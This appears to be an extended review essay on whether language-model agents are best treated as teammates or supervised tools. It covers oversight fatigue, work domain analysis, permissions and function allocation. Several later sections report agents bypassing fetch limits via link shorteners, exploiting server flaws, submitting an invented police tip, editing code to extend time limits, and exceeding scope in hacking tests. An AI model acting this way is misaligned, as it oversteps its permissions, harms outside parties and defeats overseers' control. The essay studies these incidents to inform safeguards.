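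These findings complicate the test of Lou and colleagues' premise. If managers' understanding declined even with an unchanged model, open-ended agency might not be the cause, because Bainbridge and Endsley give reason to expect the same decline with any reliable machine that people only watch. The test would need another group of managers who kept cleaning some of the records by hand. If their understanding held up, the first group's decline would be due to only watching the agent, not to its open-endedness.

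### How closely people check language-model agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the ironies of automation to language-model agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that users have to pursue a goal, grant permissions, check results and foresee side effects while the agent generates material faster than anyone can review it, and that extended use erodes the skills they need for this oversight. They also warn that training on people's responses creates a feedback loop that reinforces poor oversight. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns earlier automation and chatbots, but newer experiments test parts of the argument on agents.

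Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Each person encountered correct code, code with a defect that made an automatic check fail, and code with a silent defect that passed the checks. The researchers recorded what participants did, where they looked and how confident they felt. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident, either because they ran only generic checks or because they misread evidence of the defect. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one person described how checking lapses: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

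Bainbridge advised in 1983 that automatic systems should fail obviously, because automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control. An agent that fills a gap in a customer's address with a plausible guess hides the gap in much the same way.

Attention also seems to fade within a single session. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People may do better on their own projects, because the testers had no code of their own at risk and the company was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

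The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. That fits Bainbridge's conclusion that an alarm system has to monitor for rare abnormalities. It also raises Bainbridge's next question of who will notice when the alarm system isn't working.

People look harder at plans than at individual permission requests. Users of Claude Code approve nearly every request but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, points out that somebody who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later command. The manager might approve "merge entries that share an email address" and never see the two branches. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do.

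The evidence over a longer period is more mixed. *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the Anthropic study that Digital Watch reported on, reports that full auto-approval rose from about 20% of new users' sessions to over 40% among people with 750 or more sessions, while interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. The continuity view predicts the rise in auto-approval but, at least on a simple reading, not the rise in interruptions, because an operator who has drifted out of the loop should interrupt less often. However, people who found the agent hard to supervise may have given up long before their 750th session. Neither figure shows how many errors users missed, so *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, the quality of interventions, and recovery, as well as the time and mental effort that oversight takes.

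The proposed remedies have changed little in four decades. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift. Mitchell and colleagues want deliberate points of friction in the software, rotation of the people who oversee agents, and procedures that preserve their skill in the underlying work. For the sales manager, this might mean cleaning 50 records by hand every month, a real drawback when the agent was meant to remove that chore.

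### The requirement that agents may not meet

The older researchers have a good record of anticipating what goes wrong, but the problems they anticipated may not be fixable. Klein's group made predictability a condition of teamwork, and that condition can be correct even if nobody can meet it. The theory is consistent both with a team that fails because its agent is erratic and with a team that succeeds, so a manager still doesn't know whether a particular agent is predictable enough to use.

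Klein's group proposed one way to make an adaptable agent predictable where it matters. People can set policies, which are explicit limits on the agent's behaviour that they can change without rewriting its code. If the database refuses deletions from the agent's account, the manager knows that the agent will delete nothing, however much its behaviour varies between runs. The database enforces this limit, which gives the manager much more assurance than a sentence in the prompt asking the agent not to delete anything. However, the limit covers only the actions that somebody thought to forbid.

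In the robotics contest, predictability came largely from previews. The operator's screen showed a virtual arm in the position the real arm would take, colored green if the robot could reach that position and red if it couldn't. Operators used the virtual arms for 99% of arm commands in the hose task. They could trust the preview because it displayed the robot's own solution for moving the arm. An agent's written plan isn't tied to its later actions in this way. The agent may read something new while working and depart from the plan, for good or bad reasons.

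Software can show a person exactly which tool call an agent will make next by holding the call until the person approves it. But after 50 of these permission prompts, Anthropic's testers were approving about 19 in 20 dangerous commands. The best evidence for the continuity view, on how people behave as supervisors, therefore counts against the view's most exact way of making an agent predictable.

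## The view that "teammate" was the wrong model from the start

Some researchers would drop the idea of a team and have designers build machines as tools or supervised systems. They think treating machines as teammates was already a mistake, and that language-model agents only make it easier to see. Lou and colleagues fear that a person and an agent may diverge with practice, and Klein's group thought an agent could at best take part like a novice, but both still start from the idea of a team.

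The computer scientist Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, is the bluntest of them and rejects coactive design by name: "Computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". Shneiderman blames the ten-level scale of automation for the belief that a machine can do more only if people control less, and replaces it with separate scales for automation and human control. An airbag has high automation and low human control because nobody has time to approve its release, while a piano has low automation and high human control. A camera can be high on both, since it sets its own focus while the photographer decides what to shoot. Shneiderman wants high levels of both for complex and poorly understood tasks, which would include the sales manager's clean-up.

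The case against "teammate" is that machines lack the commitments that make a team, that the word misleads people, and that it obscures who is responsible. Any one of these claims could be true without the others.

### Commitments

Groom (2008), in *What's the Best Role for a Robot?*, restates an argument that Groom and the psychologist Clifford Nass had made a year earlier. Research on human teams suggests that teammates have a common goal, share mental models, put the group's needs before their own, welcome depending on each other, know and fulfil their roles, and trust one another. Groom thought all of this depended on conversation. A person who can't talk things through with a robot can't be sure they share a goal, and so can't trust it when the risks are high. No robot of the time came close to holding a full conversation.

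Language-model agents have removed most of that obstacle. The manager can ask why two records became one and get a sensible answer. But Groom wanted conversation because it lets people check for the goals and motives that make a teammate's behaviour understandable. People expect a colleague to avoid danger, for example, and would feel let down by a robot that stayed in a fire and was destroyed. A fluent answer is weaker evidence of such motives in an agent than in a colleague, for the same reason that a typed promise doesn't satisfy the Basic Compact.

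In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) object to the teammate model for reasons that would remain even if machines got better at conversation. They hold that collaboration assumes parties of similar status, with comparable intentions or moral responsibility. A machine may have a lot of freedom in how it pursues its goals, but at least one person always chooses those goals, and that person may not be the one working with it. They call workplace AI "primarily an extension of capital, not of labor". The sales manager's employer would probably own the agent, and could have it record how fast the manager approves merges. A human assistant might be asked to do the same, but could refuse or warn the manager.

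This is in tension with the claim by Lou and colleagues that agents can revise their own objectives. If the agent moves from merging duplicate records to deleting dormant accounts, it isn't obvious that anyone chose the deletions. Evans and colleagues could answer that the manager chose the goal of clean records and the agent chose only the means. That seems right about who is in charge, but it won't help the manager much, because the harm came from the means the agent chose.

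Teaming researchers can reply that their definition included none of this. The definition in the 2020 review by O'Neill and colleagues requires interdependent work, a common goal and a distinct role for the agent. "Team" in this sense describes how people have arranged the work. If the manager needs the agent's matches to finish, and the agent needs the manager's rulings on unpaid bills, the two have to coordinate whatever the agent's moral status.

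The reply works well against the claim about commitments if researchers keep to the modest definition, but some don't. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, the May 2026 review, repeats advice to stop viewing AI as a tool and treat it as a "genuine teammate", which sounds like more than a pattern of dependence. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, find the debate "quite sterile" and prefer the word "sidekick". Still, experiments can test whether people behave differently when they think of a machine as a teammate.

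### What the word does to people

In a book chapter excerpted in *Hitting the Books*, Shneiderman cites Lionel Robert's warning that humanlike robots lead people to become attached to them and misuse them, to expect them to take responsibility, and to misjudge what they are for. Shneiderman also quotes Groom and Nass's conclusion that "robots fail as teammates", which they attribute partly to people reacting badly when they expect a human teammate and don't get one.

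But Shneiderman's main complaint is that the teammate model misleads designers. One team working on rescue robots turned the robot's camera images into text messages describing what it was "seeing", when the operator would have learned more, and sooner, from a photograph. The designers had copied the way a person reports back and given up something that machines do better. Shneiderman doesn't object to users calling their computers teammates, so the chapter gives less support than its tone suggests to the claim that the word misleads users.

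Groom's paper also gives a reason to doubt that changing the label would solve the problem. In a study of homes with a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, half the families developed a social relationship with it, although designers had treated it as a machine that completes a task. They named it and talked to it, and some arranged "play dates" for several Roombas to clean together. Groom lists natural language among the things that make people respond socially to computers, so people will probably respond this way to an agent that writes polite emails, whatever it is called.

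Yan (2026), in *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate*, tested humanlike cues in six studies with a total of 1,128 participants. Each study compared two conditions that differed in wording, in instructions to imagine the AI in a certain way, or in pictures of more or less humanlike machines. Stronger cues moderately increased people's stated willingness to collaborate in four studies, by 0.36 to 0.68 standard deviations, and had no clear effect in the other two. Participants reported what they would do in an imagined situation and never worked with an AI system, so the studies can't show whether the extra willingness was misplaced.

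The May 2026 review, which also covers behaviour, includes 104 experimental and field studies from 2015 to August 2025. Of these, 19% were set in games, 12% in aviation and defence, and 9% in healthcare. The reviewers did not formally grade the studies' quality, so their findings are better treated as leads than as settled results.

One of the studies found that people generally start out thinking of AI as a tool but widen their idea of its role when someone prompts them. In another, from engineering design, people trained to treat the AI as a teammate performed better over the long term and were more satisfied than people trained to treat it as a tool. This is the most direct evidence against Shneiderman, but the reviewers attribute the benefit to explicit coordination strategies and clear expectations, both of which a good course on using a tool could teach.

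Some results support the view that "teammate" was the wrong model. People who had trained in all-human teams seemed to carry over expectations that didn't fit an AI partner, and their later teams with AI did worse. Conflict was higher when people liked an AI system as a colleague and lower when they thought it intellectually capable. In one study, some people never got past early conflict with an AI teammate, and those who did stressed that the user had to lead. But people who believed that their teammates were autonomous agents thought better of them and coordinated more effectively than all-human teams.

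On this evidence, the word "teammate" seems to help when it prompts people to learn how a particular machine works, and to hurt when they assume the machine works like a person.

### Who answers for mistakes

Shneiderman argues that computers are never legally or morally liable, so designers should make it clear which people are. The US Air Force changed its term for drones from "unmanned" to "remotely piloted" for this reason. Evans and colleagues similarly think that transparency may require a sharp distinction between real and "faux" peers.

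There is little direct evidence that calling an AI system a "teammate" shifts blame. Only five of the 104 studies in the May 2026 review were mainly about ethics, the category that includes judgements of responsibility. The review mentions experiments in which people showed bias in blaming AI teammates for lost games, but losing a game has no legal consequences.

Some advocates of teamwork claim that it makes responsibility clearer. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, argue that language-model agents should be "active teammates", partly because a human operator or supervisor can often be designated the responsible party. But the designated person may have little power to prevent errors. The sales manager who approved 412 merges in an afternoon, with no realistic way to check them, would be formally responsible for errors that the supplier's design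 and the firm's deadlines had made likely. Researchers call people in this position "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

Calling the manager a supervisor would not help and might make things worse, since a supervisor is the obvious person to blame. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* (2022) proposes judging the collaboration as a whole, because actions that are each acceptable can together produce a bad result. For example, the agent might correctly list every account with no orders for three years, and the manager might delete those accounts, as company policy allows, without either having checked whether any were involved in a legal dispute. This approach keeps the idea of collaboration and still leaves people responsible for how the collaboration is designed.

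### Supervision in practice

If supervision is to replace teamwork as the model, it also needs a definition. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, studied 698 threads from two Reddit communities that had become active on 30 January 2026. One discussed OpenClaw, software for running one's own agents, and the other discussed Moltbook, a social network for agents. Both talked about human control, but OpenClaw users mostly meant permissions, spending limits and ways to undo an action, while the Moltbook community was more concerned with who was behind an agent's posts and whether to take them seriously.

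Shi and DiFranzo measure the difference between the communities' themes at 0.418, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). That number probably overstates the disagreement about control. The statistical model sorted threads into three topics whose most common words included "openclaw" and "moltbook", so part of the measured difference could come from the communities' names. A single analyst then matched the topics to themes, and the posts cover only about a week. Still, it is plausible that the communities differ about control, which makes a firm's promise of "human control" over its agents vague on its own.

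*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a July report from the research institute Data & Society, describes what it takes to control agents in a computational biology laboratory. The lab's biologists and computer scientists were testing whether agents, including Claude Code and Codex, could do ordinary lab work in a way that scientists would accept. Passi and Singh divide oversight into steering before a run, monitoring during it and auditing afterward.

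The strongest case concerns auditing. An agent had to compare the speed of fruit flies with a small light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Its figures fell within the tolerance the scientists had set, so a check of the output alone would have passed them. The team found the mistake only when they went through the agent's steps. It had used one fly to stand for the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. Similarly, a customer list could have the right number of entries even if the rule used to match them was wrong.

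Reading through an agent's steps is slow, however. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their log was 7,230 words long. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker, but the explanation may be wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

Monitoring lets people catch errors before they spread, but gives them even less time to understand what they see. Passi and Singh therefore recommend showing a few telling signs instead of everything the agent does. Ryo, the lead researcher, had one such sign for a task that labelled a fly's leg as up or down at each moment of its step. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if they don't alternate in a plot, a person can see at a glance that there is a mistake. But Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts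 from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame and leave the plot looking fine. The case is also weaker evidence than the fly averages, because the team examined its agents' work after the runs rather than watching them continuously. It suggests what a monitor could look for, but doesn't show whether anyone would notice it in time.

Steering means setting an agent's limits and guiding it before it starts. The team argued about how much of the method to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that the longer prompt could "smuggle a solution", so that a success would be little evidence of the agent's ability. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the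 minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. Giving away the solution is fine outside a test, but a manager who has to spell out every matching rule has already done much of the work.

Hard limits take less writing, but the agent must not be able to change them. In 2024, Sakana AI found that when experiments exceeded a time limit, its automated research system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster.

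Passi and Singh describe a few cases from one laboratory and give no error rates. But the people there had expert knowledge, and it was part of their job to look for agents' mistakes. A sales manager with other work to do would probably find all three practices harder.

### What a supervisor still needs

Treating an agent as a tool still requires people to anticipate what it will do, which is difficult. The *Book Review* from HFES, the US human factors society, reports that Shneiderman wants automation to be comprehensible, predictable and controllable. These properties are very close to the observability, predictability and directability of coactive design, which Shneiderman rejects. Passi and Singh likewise say that to step in effectively, people must know a system's limits, see what it does and be able to direct it. They expect knowing the limits to let users anticipate mistakes.

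Language-model agents don't fit neatly into the idea of a tool either. Nobody needs to supervise a lift closely, because its designers fixed what it does and it runs in a standard shaft. Shneiderman expects people to hand over more control as the conditions of a task become standardised. The manager's request has no standard conditions, and the agent chooses many of the steps itself.

The view changes what safeguards designers look for. Someone who thinks of the agent as a colleague may be satisfied when it agrees to ask before deleting anything, while someone who thinks of it as equipment will want a lock on the database, a log of changes and a person with the authority to switch it off. Shneiderman adds reviews of near misses and independent oversight, both modelled on civil aviation. Passi and Singh want firms to secure access to the logs before they adopt an agent, and to give the people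 who oversee it time, training and the power to stop it. These measures put more of the burden on suppliers and employers, where much of it belongs. But on Tuesday the manager can only use a log to find out which 600 customers received Monday's email. Preventing the email would have required someone to foresee that the agent might send it.

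## Can the work be bounded in advance?

Preventing the email takes foresight, which is easier when the work can go in only a few directions. Much teaming research starts from a list. Designers who follow Fitts need functions to assign, designers who use coactive design need steps for their table, and the researchers at the aircraft laboratory planned even the surprises in advance. Lou and colleagues think this kind of planning fails for open-ended agents, and an agent with a web browser and a command line can certainly do many things its user never imagined.

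How much this matters depends on what the list has to include. Some methods prepared in advance can handle some surprises. The National Academies cite experiments on plays, which are named templates of behaviour that a supervisor calls as a coach would. The plays still reduced people's workload in conditions their designers hadn't planned for. One branch of human factors, which grew out of work that nobody could script, doesn't use a list of tasks at all.

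### Constraints in place of tasks

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen laid the foundations of work domain analysis, and Kim Vicente explained it more readably in a 1999 book. A work domain is the part of the world that a team acts on. The analyst describes its purposes, resources and constraints on action. Vicente leaves people's activities out of the description entirely, although some of Rasmussen's examples include them.

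Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan (2005), in *Work Domain Analysis*, use an ordinary home to explain the method. They describe a domain at five levels, from what it is for down to the things in it. For the sales manager's customer records, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the analyst wants to know | Customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purposes | What is the domain for? | Selling to existing customers; meeting legal duties to keep or erase data |
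| Values and priority measures | How can people tell whether it is going well? | Accuracy, privacy, customers' goodwill, few duplicates |
| Purpose-related functions | What must it be able to do? | Identify each customer, keep their order history, reach them |
| Object-related processes | What can its resources do? | Searching, merging, emailing, restoring a backup |
| Physical objects | What is there? | Database, backup copies, old invoices, email account, telephones |

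The entries below any item in the table show how people could achieve it, and the entries above show why it matters. Suppose a fault wipes the telephone numbers from 200 accounts, and the firm has no procedure for this. Someone who knows that the numbers are there to reach customers can look for other ways to reach them, and will find the backup, the old invoices and the email account. The analyst never imagined the fault but recorded the resources that help with it. A work domain analysis can therefore still be of some use when the steps in a task list no longer work.

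The method was meant for coping with such events. *Integrated System Design* (Naikar and Elix, 2016) cites studies that found unanticipated events to be the greatest threat to hospitals, power plants and similar workplaces. Designers can't supply ready-made solutions to events they can't predict, so workers have to "finish the design". The paper describes research on a large American fire department with a rule against attacking a fire from opposite sides, because one crew can push the fire into the other. One firefighter recalled a fire where attacking from opposite sides was the crews' main tactic. The department accepted departures from its rules as long as they served its goals and were unlikely to hurt anyone.

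The method leaves the tasks open but assumes that someone can identify the constraints. The analyst draws a boundary around the domain in the third of nine steps, before building the model, and then revises the model in at least three rounds. Naikar and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully specify how to do this. The process is slow even for experts, so few firms would use it for a customer list.

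The constraints also differ in kind. Naikar's book *Work domain analysis* distinguishes causal systems from intentional ones. In a causal system, most constraints are physical laws. Heating a sealed tank raises the pressure whether or not the operator remembers that it will. In an intentional system, such as a sales office, the constraints are mostly people's purposes, rules and habits. No physical law stops someone with the password from emailing 600 customers. Employees usually don't do it because they know they shouldn't, and an analyst can easily forget to write down something that every employee knows.

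New technology can also make an old analysis out of date. In *work domain analysis a not atypical scenario* (2024), a practitioner imagines a young engineer inheriting an earlier study of an air operations centre, and wonders whether the study would reflect the software going into the next centre. Ernst, Militello and Roth address this problem by having analysts describe the "envisioned world" first, and have applied this method to a planned US Army reconnaissance aircraft. Analysts can do this for an aircraft with a long development programme, but an office agent's resources change whenever somebody connects it to another system, which may take a few minutes.

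### Counting the possibilities

Critics of advance planning can point out that an agent may have too many possible sequences of actions for a designer to review one by one. If an agent has 20 options at each step and a run lasts 30 steps, there are 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, possible sequences. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10²² years to check them all.

This alone proves little, because human work can also be done in a huge number of ways. A manager writing a 30-word email, with 20 plausible choices for each word, faces the same 10³⁹ possibilities and usually finishes it quickly. Even in the aircraft task, which was about as bounded as work gets, the software pilot chose from 109 waypoints, and there are about 10²⁴ routes through 12 of them without repeats.

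Constraints can exclude a danger without anyone listing the possible sequences of actions. Suppose five of the agent's 20 options delete records or send messages, and the firm removes them. About 10³⁵ sequences remain, still far too many to check, but none of them deletes records or sends messages.

This sum wrongly treats options as separate from one another. A command line counts as one option, yet an agent can type almost anything into it. If the firm takes away the email tool, the agent may still be able to write a short program that sends email, or use the contact form on a customer's website. The constraint works only if it covers every route to the result. General tools increase the number of possible sequences, but they matter more because they add routes that the person writing the constraints may not know about.

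### A software pilot among people

The experiments with the software pilot give some idea of how an older machine handled conditions its designers had not prepared it for. Cooke and colleagues compared 30 teams in three groups of ten. The pilot was the ACT-R program in one group and a student as inexperienced as the other two crew members in another. In the third, an experimenter played an expert pilot and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time. McNeese, Demir and colleagues later reported the comparison in a journal article, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018).

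| Average result | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (teams start each mission with 1,000 points and lose some for faults) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (also out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |

Teams with the software pilot scored about as well as teams with novice pilots, and the difference could be chance. That was a considerable achievement at the time. But the software flew worse than the novices, and its teams took longer to get a good photograph. Its teams' scores also fell between the first mission and the fifth, while the expert's teams improved and the novices' teams showed no clear change.

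The program scored 889 as a pilot in 120 test runs with simple software crewmates, well above the human novices, but it averaged 608 with human crewmates. Its scores with people also varied about three times as much as the novices' did. The aircraft, the waypoints and the pilot's job were much the same, so working with people probably explains much of the drop. The program stopped interacting on four missions, even though its crewmates' messages were timely and well structured. The researchers treated this as a technical fault and estimated the missing scores statistically.

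The researchers called their planned surprises "roadblocks". The odds of overcoming a roadblock were about four times as high for teams with the expert as for novice-led teams, and about seven times as high as for teams with the software pilot. Novice-led teams did better than teams with the software pilot, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

A new target called for nothing beyond the program's usual controls, so these results don't quite show that it failed because events left its domain. Human novices also handled the roadblocks badly. The expert added well-timed communication. Crews with the software pilot gave fewer status updates and repeated their requests more often. In novice-led crews, questions about what the others were doing fell from an average of 14.2 in the first mission to 7.4 in the fifth, presumably because the crews learned what to expect. In crews with the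 program, the average hardly changed, from 5.5 to 5.8. The list of situations was adequate for this simulation, but the program was much better at its own job than at recognizing when its teammates needed something.

### Agents that find another way

When the software pilot failed badly, it went quiet, so its crewmates at least had a chance of noticing. A language-model agent that meets an obstacle usually tries something else. This persistence is much of what makes it useful. If the customer database rejects a file, the manager would like the agent to convert the file without sending a message about it. But the same persistence can lead the agent to bypass a restriction that somebody meant it to respect.

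Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases where the company's Claude models did this on real websites. In different cases, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own page-fetching tool, or submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. One such submission was an invented tip to the police, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less serious than security incidents it had reported earlier.

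The link shorteners and the form illustrate different gaps. Somebody had limited which pages the tool could fetch, but the limit covered only one route to them. With the form, there may have been no limit at all. Few people would think to write "do not send the police a made-up tip" in the instructions for a software test, because any human tester would already know not to. An analyst could close the first gap by studying the tool more carefully. The second is harder to close because there is no obvious end to the things everyone knows that the instructions would have to list.

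The firefighters also broke a rule, and researchers who study adaptation admire them for it. They knew the rule's purpose and could judge that this purpose didn't apply at that fire. In terms of the five levels, they gave up a usual process while respecting the department's values. An agent may have the goal and the tools, which are the top and bottom of the table, but not much of what lies between. Better instructions can supply some of what is missing.

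Anthropic selected its cases because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how often this happens. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a rate, though for an unusual task. In a hacking exercise, the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

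A hacking exercise is far more likely to prompt this behaviour than a customer database is, so the 21% rate is a poor guide to office work. But the behaviour did not appear in the other 34 runs, which shows how a few trials can miss it. If each run had the same independent chance of going wrong, someone who tried the model five times would have had about a 31% chance of seeing no problem. A sales manager who watches a few good clean-ups and concludes that the agent stays within bounds is relying on even weaker evidence.

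### Building the boundary

If the constraints don't exist in nature and the agent can't be relied on to infer them, people have to build them. This changes the concept of a work domain, because the firm has to decide where the boundary should be and make the software enforce it, while in the original method the analyst discovers and describes an existing one.

Permissions are the most direct way to bound the work in advance. The limits that Klein's group proposed cover only what somebody thought to forbid, but a firm can instead forbid everything it hasn't allowed. For example, it could let the manager's agent read the customer table and write proposed merges to a separate table, but not delete anything or connect to the internet. The firm then doesn't have to think of forbidding the contact form on a customer's website, because the agent can't reach any website. The firm could also extend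 the agent's authority in stages as evidence accumulates.

This works well for things the firm owns. It is harder on the web, where other people own the sites and each site has its own rules, many of them unwritten. The firm can limit the agent to approved sites, but then the agent can't look up whether a customer has closed down unless somebody has already approved the right site.

*The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) reports two days of small, informal tests in September 2026. Most of the time, Claude hadn't itself read the page it was supposed to read. Claude Code refused to open Reddit, the BBC, The Economist and The Verge. It checks each address against a safety blocklist that Anthropic maintains before sending any request, and Anthropic doesn't publish the criteria. Some sites do their own blocking. CNN returned an error to Claude and a normal page to an ordinary request.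 These are one person's results and may already be out of date, but they show how a boundary can make an agent less useful without the user knowing where the boundary is. A manager who receives a confident summary of a page may not realise that the agent never saw it.

Isolation goes further and puts the agent in an environment with no connection to anything that matters. The manager could run the clean-up on a copy of the database and check the result before applying it. But if a customer places an order while the agent is merging that customer's two records, the copy will be out of date and somebody will have to reconcile it with the original.

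An isolated environment also has to actually be isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during hacking tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but because of a configuration mistake Claude was on the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and found the fourth after discovering that the scan had missed some transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude look more closely at 9.2 million of them, and found no other cases as serious. Few firms could check their own isolation on that scale, and Anthropic ran these checks after the unauthorised access had happened.

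The same cases show the weakness of a stated operating domain, which is a description of the conditions under which a machine should work. Makers of self-driving cars use these to specify the roads, weather and speeds their systems can handle. For the clean-up, the manager might write that the agent should handle only domestic accounts, contact nobody, and stop if the billing data is missing. This takes little effort and covers situations that permissions can't. But the agent has to recognise when it has left the domain, and a false description of its situation makes that harder. For example, a model that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to treat a stranger's server as real.

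A person who has stopped watching closely probably won't notice either, so the National Academies called in 2022 for methods to detect situations an AI system wasn't trained to handle. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a partial answer, an automatic classifier that checks for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also found that models had used configuration mistakes in its test environments, although none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. A classifier helps with cases that nobody listed, but its judgements during the run can be wrong, as those of Anthropic's check on permission prompts sometimes were. It is therefore more useful as a second barrier behind permissions than as a replacement for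 them.

Boundaries also take up organisations' time. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before they could return to their previous roles. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further after the October cases and cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The UK institute also no longer includes internet access as standard in its hacking tests. These decisions seem sensible, but they make the tests less like the settings where people will use the models, and an agent that behaves well without web access might not behave well with it.

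The disagreement about closed lists seems to focus on actions when it should focus on constraints. Teaming methods can work without a complete list of actions, even when an agent has general tools. But general tools weaken the assumption that the constraints are known and will hold. For a database that the firm controls, people can largely restore that assumption with permissions and backups. For an agent on the open web, they can restore it only by giving up much of the benefit of web access.

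### A test of the list

Researchers could test how fully a job's constraints can be listed in advance. Analysts would study an office job such as the database clean-up and write down every constraint they think matters. An agent would then do the job on several hundred copies of the database, each with a different surprise, such as a legal dispute, a missing table or a customer who has died. People from the firm who hadn't seen the list would mark every action they would regret.

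If nearly all the regrettable actions broke a constraint on the list, the analysts would have bounded the work, and the remaining problem would be enforcing the constraints. If new kinds of regrettable action appeared as often in the last hundred runs as in the first hundred, the list would be the wrong tool. Experienced clerks should do the same jobs for comparison, because the list might be just as incomplete for them, with their common sense covering what it leaves out.

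The researchers could then enforce the constraints and repeat the runs, counting the harm prevented and the jobs left unfinished. They would need many runs, because even after 300 without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a firm that used the agent 1,000 times a month might have ten serious failures a month.

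## Can functions be divided before the work starts?

Permissions determine what the agent may do, but not what it should do or what the sales manager should keep. Deciding that is called function allocation. Some methods in teaming research fix the allocation once, before the work starts, which is a common complaint about the field. Others let it change, but even these depend on knowing how well the person and the machine each do the work, which a firm with a new language-model agent may not know.

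### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

Fitts's list comes from a report on the future of air navigation and traffic control. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints all 11 of its statements. Fitts's group thought people were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively, and using judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including calculating), and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the method is to give each function to whichever side does it better.

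The group was more careful than many of its followers. It compared people only with "present-day machines" and warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory that explains designers' past choices, since designers do tend to automate what machines do better. They don't think it should guide new designs. Yet a 1997 review they cite found that the list, or a variant of it, was the most widely used allocation technique.

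A language-model agent doesn't fit either column. It can improvise and find patterns in messy text, which Fitts's group counted as human strengths. But it is probably worse than an ordinary database query at finding every pair of records with the same telephone number, because the query gives the same answer each time. The customer-records job could therefore be divided among the manager, the agent and a conventional program. A sensible division might have the agent write the query, the program run it and the manager decide the unusual cases.

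The ten-level scale replaced the choice between person and machine with degrees of sharing. Later versions rated the stages of a task separately, so a designer could automate information gathering heavily and decisions hardly at all. Designers could still easily pick one setting and build a machine around it. Sheridan, who co-wrote the original scale, later objected to this use, explaining that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation" (quoted in Canellas and Haga, 2020).

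### The dispute over levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) is the best-known official criticism of "levels of autonomy". The board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many military-funded studies of these levels and found them counterproductive because they drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. The board also said the studies wrongly implied that a vehicle could work at one level for a whole mission, when a mission consists of many functions, some simultaneous, and people and computers may share each one differently.

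The board's remedy was still a form of function allocation. It wanted designers to assign cognitive functions and responsibilities explicitly, and to let the assignment differ between mission phases and between roles such as a drone's pilot and the mission commander.

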